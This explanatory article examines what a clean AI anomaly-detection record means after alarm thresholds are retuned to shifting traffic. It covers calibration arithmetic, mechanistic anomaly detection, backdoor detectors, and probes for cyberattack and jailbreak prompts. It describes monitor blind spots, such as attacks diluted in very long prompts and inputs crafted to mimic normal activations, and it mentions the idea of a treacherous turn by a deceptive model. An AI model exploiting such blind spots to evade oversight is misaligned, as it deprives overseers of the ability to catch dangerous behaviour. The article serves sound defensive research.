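# What a clean AI anomaly record means after alarm thresholds have been tuned to changing deployment traffic

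## What a clean anomaly record is and how a threshold produces it

An anomaly detector for an AI system is a program that runs alongside the system, compares its activity with examples of normal operation, and raises an alarm when the difference is large enough. Human reviewers decide which alarms point to something dangerous. Over months of deployment, their verdicts form a record that the organisation running the system can use as evidence when it decides how much supervision the system still needs.

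Suppose such a system has run for six months and the reviewers have not confirmed a single anomaly. A manager therefore proposes to relax human oversight by having staff read fewer transcripts and letting the system take more actions without approval. The manager is inferring an absence of danger from an absence of confirmed alarms, much as people do when they judge a machine by its operating history. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems that act through robots and other physical devices, warns that an absence of recorded harm can come from limited use, conservative operators, incomplete reporting or chance. An anomaly record has a further weakness because the people who keep it also set the alarm threshold, and they can change it when the alarms become a burden.

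### From an input to a log entry

A detector learns what counts as normal from reference data, such as several thousand conversations that staff have checked and found ordinary. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many ways of doing this. In one of the simplest, they ran trusted examples through a language model, recorded its activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer), and calculated the average and spread of those numbers. A new input's anomaly score is the distance between its activations and the average, scaled by the spread (statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance).

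Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which an alarm goes off. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) observes that practitioners often choose this threshold by intuition or by inspecting a plot, so nobody can tell in advance how often normal cases will set off the alarm. A more careful method uses calibration data, a second batch of harmless examples that played no part in building the score. The second batch is needed because a detector tends to fit its own reference data unusually well. Fresh harmless cases therefore score somewhat higher, and a threshold taken from the reference scores would be too low.

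When a score passes the threshold, a reviewer reads the transcript or the list of actions and decides whether the alarm was justified. The verdict goes into the log. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that logs also identify the versions of the system and model, the proposed and executed actions, any intervention, the timing and the outcome. An anomaly record should also include the threshold in force that day, because without it nobody can compare one month's alarms with another's. Cases that score below the threshold normally aren't reviewed and leave at most a stored score.

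A quiet record is a period with few or no alarms. A clean record is a period in which reviewers confirmed no alarm as dangerous. A record can be clean without being quiet, as when reviewers dismiss all 4,000 of a detector's alarms, or quiet without being clean, as when a detector raises only one alarm and reviewers confirm it as dangerous. The first kind is somewhat reassuring because people examined the 4,000 strangest cases, although its value depends on whether they stayed attentive through thousands of dismissals. When a record is both quiet and clean, reviewers have examined few cases, if any.

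### Counting the errors

Suppose the system handles 10,020 cases in some period, and 20 of them are dangerous.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless cases | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Of the 112 alarms, 100 are false, so reviewers spend about 89% of their effort on harmless cases even though the false-positive rate is only 1%.

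Outside an experiment, nobody has the whole table. Reviewers can fill in the alarm column if they judge each alarm correctly. They know that 9,908 cases raised no alarm, but not how many of those were dangerous. Because dangerous cases are rare, reviewers can still estimate the false-positive rate quite well, but they can't estimate sensitivity, which depends on the eight missed cases. In a clean record, the number of dangerous cases that raised an alarm is zero instead of 12. It would be zero if the period contained no dangerous cases, and also if it contained 20 and none of them raised an alarm.

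Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one 0.5. Because AUROC measures ranking rather than performance at a particular threshold, it can be badly misleading. If a detector scores every dangerous case higher than exactly 95% of harmless cases, its AUROC is 0.95, which most papers would report as a good result. That detector catches every dangerous case if the operator tolerates a false-positive rate of 6%, but none if the operator tolerates only 1%.

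The names of these measures can mean different things in different papers. Much of the relevant research concerns out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those on which a model was trained, and some of it counts the normal, "in-distribution" case as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows that convention, so a "false positive" there is an unusual input that the detector wrongly accepted as normal, which is a missed alarm. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) counts the unusual input as positive, which matches the usage here. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark built on medical images, mixes the two conventions. It defines unusual inputs as positive but reports a measure called FPR@95 at the point where the detector accepts 95% of normal data.

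A reported "FPR95" of 20% can mean two different things, depending on the definition. Under the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), the detector misses a fifth of unusual cases while about 5% of normal cases raise an alarm. According to the same survey, other studies fix detection of unusual cases at 95% and report the share of normal cases rejected, so the same figure would mean that a fifth of normal cases raise an alarm. Swapping the normal and unusual labels does not change AUROC, as long as the direction of the score is also reversed.

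### Setting a threshold from harmless examples

Dangerous examples are scarce, so operators usually set the threshold from harmless ones alone. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give the standard rule in the course of building a detector for adversarial images, pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool a classifier. Choose the false-positive rate α that the operator will tolerate. Score n harmless calibration examples and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Then calculate

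k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold. With 200 examples and a tolerated rate of 5%, (201)(0.95) is 190.95, so k is 191. Nine of the calibration scores lie above the 191st.

The rule relies on a symmetry between old and new cases that statisticians call exchangeability. If a new harmless case differs from the 200 old ones only in coming later, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 201 positions when all the scores are ranked together. It raises an alarm only if it lands in one of the top ten, and the chance of that is 10/201, just under 5%. In general the chance is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which never exceeds α.

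By the same arithmetic, 200 examples are too few to set a rate of 0.1%, because (201)(0.999) is 200.799, so k is 201, and there is no 201st score. Yun and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in this case. That keeps the guarantee, but only because the detector never raises an alarm, so an operator who followed the rule would get a clean record whatever the system did. The lowest rate above zero that 200 examples can support is 1/201, or about 0.5%, and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 examples. Operators have a reason to want the lower rate, since a system that handles a million harmless cases a day would raise roughly 5,000 false alarms at 0.5% and 1,000 at 0.1%. But if an operator placed the threshold by eye somewhere above the highest of the 200 scores, the data could not distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

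Even with enough examples, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to equal α only as an average over many possible calibration sets, while an operator has only one, as *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) points out. To be confident about that one set, the operator has to choose a stricter threshold, which reduces sensitivity somewhat. With a target of 5%, Yun and colleagues found that the achieved rate varied by 2 percentage points with 100 calibration images and by a quarter of a point with 2,500.

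A larger calibration set does not protect against a change in traffic. The symmetry argument holds only if future harmless cases resemble the calibration cases. A new group of customers, a new language or a software update can break that resemblance without making anything dangerous, which is called benign distribution shift. This shift can push the false-positive rate well above α, so Yun and colleagues call for recalibration on harmless data from the new conditions. If ordinary traffic instead becomes more uniform, harmless scores fall and the record shows fewer alarms, even though nobody has changed the settings.

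More important for reading a clean record, the rule controls only false alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that the proof does not depend on how well the score separates normal from abnormal cases, though this determines how many real anomalies the detector finds. A detector that assigned every case a random number would satisfy the guarantee at 5%. It would also catch 5% of dangerous cases, and if 20 of them passed through, it would miss all 20 about 36% of the time.

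### Looking for unusual reasons

Scores of this kind can be assigned to a model's inputs, outputs or internal computation. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses the internal computation to look for outputs that the model produced for an unusual reason, whether or not the input or output looks odd. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal Alignment Research Center (ARC) account of his joint work there with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally.

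In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. On trusted training examples, the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is in the vault. In a new situation, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, but this time a robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture is identical, so a check on outputs finds nothing. A detector that could test whether the normal reason still explains the prediction would find that it does not.

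In the more general form, researchers take a measurable feature of the model's output and explain why it varies across the trusted data. For each new input, they then check how much of the result the same explanation accounts for. The method's main attraction was that it needs no list of bad reasons. In an interview with Xu, Filan (2023) described the aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. Christiano hoped the approach would expose a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves its hidden aims, then acts against its operators once deployed. The model's answers in training and deployment would come from different mechanisms, even if the same parts of the network produced both.

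A clean record from such a detector would be useful because it could support the claim that a model is safe without requiring a full understanding of the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes complete reverse-engineering of large networks as intractable. A mechanistic detector only has to notice that an unfamiliar mechanism is active. Specialists can then examine that one case with interpretability tools, the methods for working out what a network computes. If the model was safe on the trusted data, and every later output was produced for the same reasons, then the later outputs should be safe too, even if nobody has spelled out those reasons.

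Both conditions are hard to meet. Christiano wrote that researchers did not yet have an adequate notion of what counts as an "explanation" of a model's behaviour. He also proposed a cautious procedure for cases where many reasons produce the same good behaviour. Researchers prepare the training data so that bad reasons account for at most a tiny share, ε, of that behaviour. Since they cannot tell which reasons are bad, they treat any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the behaviour as possibly the complete good set, and they accept a new output only if every such set explains it. The procedure therefore uses rarity as a proxy for danger, rejecting any output that depends entirely on a reason rarer than ε in the training data.

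Christiano recognized that rare reasons are often harmless. If no one tried to rob the vault in the training data, a clever and honest defence against a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to stay on camera, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering. ARC treats this as the severe kind of false positive. For deceptive models, Christiano thought it might be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and apply human oversight there. This works only as long as people keep examining what the detector flags.

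Working versions exist, mostly tested on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that researchers plant in a model to be set off by a particular trigger. Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to a model's parameters and check whether its performance on a new input rises and falls with its performance on trusted examples. If the two vary independently, the new input probably depends on a different mechanism. On language models with several types of planted backdoor, their detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. Researchers chose those mechanisms and knew which inputs would trigger them, so the figure does not measure how well the detector would do against a mechanism that arose by itself in training.

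### Three sources of silence

Behind six months in which the detector raised hardly any alarms, there can be three quite different histories.

The system may contain no dangerous mechanism, meaning an internal process that would produce harmful behaviour under some conditions. The proposal to relax oversight is based on the assumption that it contains none.

Alternatively, a dangerous mechanism may exist that the detector could not pick up. The mechanism may never have run, because the conditions for it did not arise in those six months. ARC distinguishes recognising a backdoor when its trigger arrives from finding one in a model at rest, which is much harder, and a detector that scores live traffic does not help with the second task. The mechanism may also have run in traffic outside the detector's scope, the range of traffic, signals and severity levels that it covers. Or it may have run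 within scope and received ordinary scores. Johnston and colleagues give reason to take this last possibility seriously. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt named one kind of character and to use a faulty shortcut when it named another. They then built detectors from easy examples of the correct behaviour and tested them on harder questions of both kinds. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had learned both behaviours on questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, yet the average AUROC on these questions stayed below 0.8. These were simple quirks with simple triggers and no attempt at concealment. An adversary can make detection harder still. Keenan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers crafted inputs that produced harmful behaviour while imitating normal activation patterns.

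The remaining possibility is that the operators changed the settings. Dangerous cases occurred that would have raised alarms under the original configuration, but staff had since raised the threshold or stopped monitoring that part of the traffic to get rid of false alarms. The record improves from the day of the change, but the system is no safer. Unlike a failure to pick up the mechanism at all, this can sometimes be detected afterward. If the operator raised the threshold but kept the scores, anyone can apply the old threshold to them and list the alarms that would have sounded. This isn't possible for traffic the operator stopped monitoring, because it has no scores.

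## How harmless changes in deployment raise false alarms

Operators have little reason to change an alarm threshold until there are more alarms than they can review. Alarms can multiply without anything dangerous happening, because customers change what they ask of an AI system and the company that runs it changes the system.

### Why unfamiliar traffic scores high

The Mahalanobis distance provides a simple example of how a harmless change can raise a false alarm. The calculation splits a model's activations into uncorrelated directions, measures how many standard deviations a new input lies from the average in each one, then squares those numbers and adds them up to get the squared distance. For an ordinary input, each direction adds about 1. Suppose the reference data are several thousand English conversations, and one direction tracks the language of the text. English conversations barely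 differ along it, so its standard deviation is tiny, and a harmless question in French might lie eight standard deviations from the average. That direction alone would add 64 to the squared distance, as much as 64 directions together add for an ordinary input.

This sum does not depend on whether French is dangerous. The reference data describe normal operation, and the detector has no description of danger, so it can only measure how far an input departs from the reference data. A hidden mechanism that runs for the first time may produce such a departure, but so may a new customer. The detector also gives the most weight to the directions that varied least in the reference data. That helps if a backdoor produces an internal state that normal traffic never does, but it also makes the detector sensitive to departures from any habit that the early users happened to share.

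### Users, tasks and model updates

The most obvious benign shifts are new users and new topics. For example, a company might collect its reference data while its customers are software firms, then sign up a hospital, and the traffic starts to include many drug names and patient histories. Inputs can also get longer, such as when users who used to paste in a single page start uploading whole codebases.

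A change in the mix of tasks can raise the false-positive rate even when every request resembles something in the calibration data. Suppose 0.05% of support questions and 1% of coding requests raise false alarms. When support questions make up 95% of the traffic and coding requests the other 5%, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1%, or just under 0.1%. If coding grows to 30% of the traffic, the rate rises to about 0.34%.

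In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) showed that a change in the mix of familiar inputs can shift the false-alarm rate. They used an image classifier for ten kinds of object, set one threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and simulated many thousands of changes in the class proportions. The further the new mix was from the old one, the more widely the actual rates scattered around 5%. The rate can also fall, which would make a record quieter even if real anomalies were no rarer. They add that an attacker could flood a detector with false alarms from certain classes, which would eventually reduce its sensitivity to real anomalies. They propose a separate threshold for each class the classifier predicts. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of classes, so its operator would first have to find a reliable way to sort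 the traffic.

A model update can make all the reference data outdated at once. The stored averages describe the old model's activations, and the new model may produce quite different activations for the same question, so every score can change even if users ask the same things as before. The operator can rebuild the detector and restore the intended false-positive rate, but the new detector may be less sensitive than the old one. Johnston and colleagues built similar detectors for two language models of about the same size, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than chance. An ordinary update may do less harm, since these are two different models rather than two versions of one, but the operator still can't assume that a rebuilt detector works as well as the old one.

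### What image benchmarks found

Researchers who study image classifiers divide such changes into two types. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector for unusual images, defines semantic shift as a change in the labels, where classes absent from the training data appear. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as different lighting, style or image quality, while the classes stay the same. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a photograph of a lorry is a semantic shift and a blurred photograph of a dog is a covariate shift. Detectors are usually supposed to raise an alarm for the lorry but not for the dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the same example and says that the classifier should still recognise the blurry dog as a dog.

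Most early tests of these detectors left out images of familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, such as blurry photos of dogs. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) added such images and counted them as normal, and the performance of leading detectors dropped significantly. The study attributes the drop to the detectors' reliance on covariate shift, which here means a change in an image's style but not its class. In older benchmarks, the unfamiliar classes often came from collections that also looked different, so a detector could score well by detecting the difference in appearance. The study also found that a simple model of low-level image statistics could detect covariate shift almost perfectly.

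*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested a range of detectors on corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of familiar objects, and all of them reacted to the change in appearance. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes such images as confounding the model, and its new method performed about as well as most rival methods on the full-spectrum test. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), training a classifier to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs improves the detection of new classes but can significantly hurt the classifier's ability to handle familiar classes whose appearance has changed.

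Some researchers think a detector should flag a blurry photo of a dog. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag this kind of change, called covariate shift, because it can make a network's answers unreliable. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) built a detector for covariate shift because, in some specialised imaging, a change in noise or contrast can mean that the equipment has failed. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a compromise called failure detection, in which a shifted image counts as normal only if the classifier still gets it right.

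Whether an alarm is false depends on what the detector is for. An engineer worried about accuracy may want to hear about blurred images. But if the record is supposed to show that dangerous mechanisms are absent, the alarms for the blurry dog and the lorry are both false. The hospital's questions about drug doses are also harmless, even though they are new in both content and style. A language-model monitor that passed the full-spectrum test perfectly could therefore raise a false alarm on every one of those questions.

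### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports detailed measurements of how longer inputs affect a monitor. The paper tests probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from a model's activations, here taken from one middle layer. Unlike an anomaly detector, it is trained on labelled examples of both attacks and harmless prompts, so novelty alone shouldn't trigger it.

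The researchers chose cyberattacks partly because the harmless cases are hard to tell from the harmful ones. Their harmless data included ordinary coding and chat traffic as well as "hard negatives", such as a request to explain how a past data breach worked. The attacks included plain requests, conversations that became malicious only after several turns, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

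To create the shift in length, they added public code to harmless coding requests from the short test set until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). They built long attack prompts in a similar way, hiding the attack at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. None of these long prompts were used to train the main set of probes or to set their thresholds.

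Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of the error rates on a validation set. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. The researchers wanted the probes almost never to fire on ordinary prompts, but accepted an occasional alarm on a hard negative. With these weights, one more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic is worth accepting only if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten points. According to the study's list of data splits, the validation set contained only short ordinary traffic and short attacks, so the weight on hard negatives could affect how the researchers scored the finished probes but not where they set the threshold.

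The results for five of the probes show how much depends on the way a probe combines the scores of individual tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (linear probe) | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
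| Highest tokens, trained as an attention probe | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Highest tokens, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens filled the record with false alarms, probably because longer prompts give them more chances to find an extreme score. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by accident, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Real tokens are not independent, but the risk still rises with prompt length.

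Averaging has the opposite effect. An attack of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly moves the average. If a company used the linear probe and then began to accept very long inputs, its false-alarm rate on those inputs would be half the old level. Its record would improve while the probe missed nearly every attack in the new traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a language model that the researchers prompted to look for attacks, had the same problem. It missed 11% of the short ones and 55% of the long ones, while its false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%.

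The weighted error also counts missed detections much less heavily than false alarms. In the study, the linear probe had a test error of 6.18%, compared with 38.14% for the probe that fired on 82% of long harmless prompts. Those weights make sense for a company that doesn't want to interrupt its customers, but they are a poor guide to how much anyone can infer from a lack of alarms.

An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of only 1, which favours higher thresholds. For the two probes that use the highest-scoring tokens, the false-alarm rates on long prompts were 4% and 23%, compared with 44% and 82% in the later version. Those probes also missed more short attacks, at 24% and 18% compared with 8% and 10%. Kramár and colleagues changed the weight because the miss rates were so high. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, since they also used the weighted error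 to choose which of each probe's 100 training runs to keep.

The study's preferred probe uses the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it handled the long prompts well without being trained on any. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A developer who foresees a particular shift can evidently prepare for it. The long prompts were artificial and close to Gemini's maximum length, so a gradual increase in length would probably do less damage than the table suggests.

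### Harder questions for mechanistic detectors

Mechanistic anomaly detection should be less vulnerable to such changes. If a model answers a long question and a short one for the same reason, a detector that tracks reasons should treat them alike. Johnston and colleagues tested this on "quirky" models, which use a faulty shortcut for one group of characters. The reference data came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four names from the group that gets correct answers. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used twelve new names from each group, so even the harmless test cases differed from the reference data in difficulty and wording.

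The average AUROC across detectors varied greatly by task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the low scores are weak evidence about how well the detectors work. On the hemisphere, inference and science questions, Llama never properly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of character, so there was no odd behaviour to detect. Among Llama's low scores, only those for city populations and sentiment are failures of detection.

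The science questions contained an extreme, accidental shift. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A detector that learned what was normal from the easy questions had therefore seen almost no examples of the model correctly answering "false". Johnston and colleagues kept the task to test whether their detectors could cope with such a change. The best detector on Mistral scored only 0.64.

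On sentiment, the detectors seem to have failed for a different reason. EleutherAI, where two of the three researchers work, had earlier published plots of Mistral's activations. In a middle layer, the sentiment plots showed no separation between normal and anomalous cases or between easy and hard ones, so the detectors had little signal to use, whether or not the traffic had shifted.

In the plots for city populations, the main direction of variation separated normal cases from anomalous ones. The second showed a benign shift, separating the easy reference cases from the hard but normal test cases. EleutherAI suggests that this second direction may track population size, since questions about smaller populations counted as harder. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations along both directions, so a harmless question about a small town would score higher than one about a capital city.

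AUROC may not reflect these false alarms at all. Both publications compare hard anomalous cases with hard normal ones, whereas an operator would have set the threshold on easy normal cases. Suppose every hard normal case scores above all the easy ones, and every anomalous case scores higher still. The AUROC is 1, yet a threshold set on the easy cases would raise an alarm for every hard question, harmless or not. On the population task, the Mahalanobis detector in EleutherAI's earlier tests had an AUROC of at least 0.988, but an operator can't work out from this how many false alarms to expect.

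Running several detectors together may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that the results of different activation-based detectors rose and fell together across tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 in two comparisons. Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve performance.

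Keenan and colleagues report much stronger results for functional attribution, their method of making small random changes to a model's parameters. One of their planted backdoors responds to user biographies that describe a software engineer. Functional attribution detected it with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. In these tests, however, the harmless inputs came from the same source as the trusted examples, so there was no benign shift. The method also reached an AUROC of 1 on a quirky model, but Keenan and colleagues note that the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The task was addition, on which several of Johnston's detectors also reached 1 despite the shift in difficulty.

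Two of their other experiments are closer to the question. In one, they added random noise to all the trusted images but not to the test images, so the reference data no longer matched the traffic. With the heaviest noise, the AUROC of one version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while a simpler version stayed at about 0.98. The other experiment used the image benchmark from *OpenOOD*, where the aim is to flag pictures of unfamiliar things. A version of the method that scores each picture as it arrives had an AUROC of 0.87 for unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones and 0.90 for more distant ones. Keenan and colleagues rightly count this as a success for that task, but the unfamiliar pictures are harmless. An AUROC of 0.90 means that an unfamiliar picture gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one nine times out of ten. Such a detector would probably raise many false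 alarms when a deployed model's users took up a new subject.

### A worked example

A small shift in scores is enough to overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms. Suppose a detector's scores on harmless traffic follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 3.09, which 0.1% of harmless cases exceed. If the system handles a million harmless cases a day, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a day.

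New customers then arrive, and the mean harmless score rises to 0.5. The typical harmless case now scores at the old 69th percentile, a change that would be hard to notice in any single transcript. But the threshold is now only 2.59 standard deviations above the mean, so 0.48% of harmless cases exceed it and the detector raises about 4,800 false alarms a day.

The effect is so large because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution, where the share of cases above a score shrinks by a larger factor with each further step outward. If the operator had accepted a false-positive rate of 5%, with a threshold of 1.645, the same shift would have raised the rate to 12.6%, about two and a half times as high. At 0.1%, the number of false alarms rises almost fivefold. A shift therefore multiplies false alarms most at the very low false-positive rates that operators of busy systems need.

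Other changes in the harmless scores give similar counts:

| Change in harmless scores | False alarms per day |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Mean rises to 0.5 | 4,800 |
| Mean stays at 0, standard deviation rises to 1.2 | 5,000 |
| A tenth of the traffic moves to a mean of 1.5 | 6,500 |
| Mean falls to −0.5 | 165 |

When the mean score for a tenth of the traffic rises to 1.5, the overall mean rises by only 0.15, so an operator who watches the average could easily overlook the cause of the false alarms. If the mean falls instead, the record contains one-sixth as many alarms.

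A shift of half a standard deviation is small compared with the shifts in the Gemini probes' scores. If those scores had followed a bell curve of constant width, the rise in false alarms from 1.88% to 44% would mean a shift of about 1.9 standard deviations, and the rise from 1.12% to 82% would mean a shift of about 3.2.

If it takes five minutes to review an alarm, 1,000 false alarms a day take about 83 hours of staff time, or the work of ten people. At 4,800 false alarms a day, reviews take 400 hours, or the work of fifty people.

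## What raising the threshold does to detection

With ten reviewers and a detector that now raises 4,800 false alarms a day, an operator can hire forty more people, leave most of the alarms unread, or raise the threshold until about 1,000 a day remain. Raising the threshold is free and takes effect immediately, but the detector no longer raises an alarm for any dangerous case that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

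### The cost in the worked example

The number of dangerous cases that fall into that gap depends on how their scores are distributed. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical dangerous case scores three standard deviations above a typical harmless one. The detector's AUROC is then 0.98, which would count as very good in most papers. Yet at the original threshold of 3.09, which 0.1% of harmless cases exceed, only 46% of dangerous cases raise an alarm.

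When the new customers push the mean harmless score up to 0.5, the operator has to raise the threshold by the same amount, to 3.59, to get back to 1,000 false alarms a day. If the dangerous scores have not moved, 28% of them exceed the new threshold. A shift of 1.0 would require a threshold of 4.09 and leave a sensitivity of 14%. The same calculation works for the other changes in the example:

| Change in harmless scores | Threshold for 1,000 false alarms a day | Sensitivity | AUROC |
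|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 46% | 0.98 |
| Mean rises to 0.5 | 3.59 | 28% | 0.96 |
| Mean rises to 1.0 | 4.09 | 14% | 0.92 |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.2 | 3.71 | 24% | 0.97 |
| A tenth of the traffic moves to a mean of 1.5 | 3.85 | 20% | 0.97 |
| Mean falls to −0.5 | 2.59 | 66% | 0.99 |

An operator who always adjusts the threshold to produce 1,000 false alarms a day would see the same count in every row, even though sensitivity ranges from 14% to 66%. AUROC changes much less, so it shows little of the loss.

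When only a tenth of the traffic changes, sensitivity falls further than when all of it shifts by 0.5, because the operator has raised the threshold for all traffic to reduce false alarms from one group. A separate threshold for the new group would avoid most of this loss. With thresholds of 3.09 for the old traffic and 4.59 for the new, the detector still raises 1,000 false alarms a day, and it catches 42% of dangerous cases if they are spread evenly across the traffic. It catches only 6% of those in the new group.

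If harmless scores fall, the operator could lower the threshold to 2.59 and catch 66% of dangerous cases, but a drop in alarms gives nobody a reason to check the settings. The same problem arises when a shift reverses. If the new customers leave after the operator has raised the threshold to 3.59, the detector raises about 165 false alarms a day and still catches only 28% of dangerous cases. That is about a sixth as many false alarms as at the start, and two-fifths fewer dangerous cases caught.

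### When dangerous scores move too

All of this assumes that dangerous cases still score around 3. If the change in traffic adds 0.5 to every score, the mean dangerous score rises to 3.5, the threshold of 3.59 is again 0.09 above it, and sensitivity stays at 46%. A model update that raised every score by that amount would have this effect.

The effect of raising the threshold will often differ from one part of the traffic to another. In the earlier Mahalanobis distance example, French text added 64 to the squared distance of a harmless question. It would add about as much to a dangerous question in French, so a threshold set for French traffic would still separate dangerous French questions from harmless ones. A dangerous question in English gets no such addition, so if the operator uses one threshold for both languages, that question has to exceed a threshold raised to suit the French traffic.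 If dangerous scores rise on average by half as much as harmless ones, sensitivity in the worked example falls to 37%.

*SpecGuard* (2026) studied a backdoor detector for language models. The detector's score is an acceptance rate, which is higher on structured tasks with predictable answers than on open-ended summaries, so a threshold that suits one task can be badly wrong for another. Within most tasks, though, prompts that contained the backdoor's trigger remained easy to tell from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.979 on chat, 1.000 on maths problems and 0.965 on programming, but 0.874 on news summaries because the clean scores were more spread out and closer to the triggered ones. *SpecGuard* concludes that operators should recalibrate on representative traffic and don't need a new detector for every dataset. That seems reasonable for the tasks with good separation, although the worked example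 shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 can have a sensitivity of 20% when the threshold is strict enough.

To learn which case applies, an operator needs dangerous examples from the new traffic. Harmless examples show only how far the harmless scores have moved. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that controlling the false-positive rate does not limit the share of unsafe cases missed. An operator with a clean record has no confirmed dangerous cases from live traffic, so they can't tell whether the last threshold increase left sensitivity unchanged or cut it by two-fifths.

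### Recalibrating jailbreak detectors on real traffic

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of detection on language models. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal computation to recognise jailbreaks, and a baseline that flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. Three of the four internal detectors learn from examples of attacks as well as ordinary prompts, an advantage a pure anomaly detector would not have. They ran every detector on four open chat models of seven or eight billion parameters and on twelve families of published attacks.

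Each threshold was first set for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The same thresholds were then applied to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. For MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with stored examples at successive layers, the false-positive rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. The probe, the perplexity baseline and the GradSafe detector also exceeded 5% on all four models. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the target.

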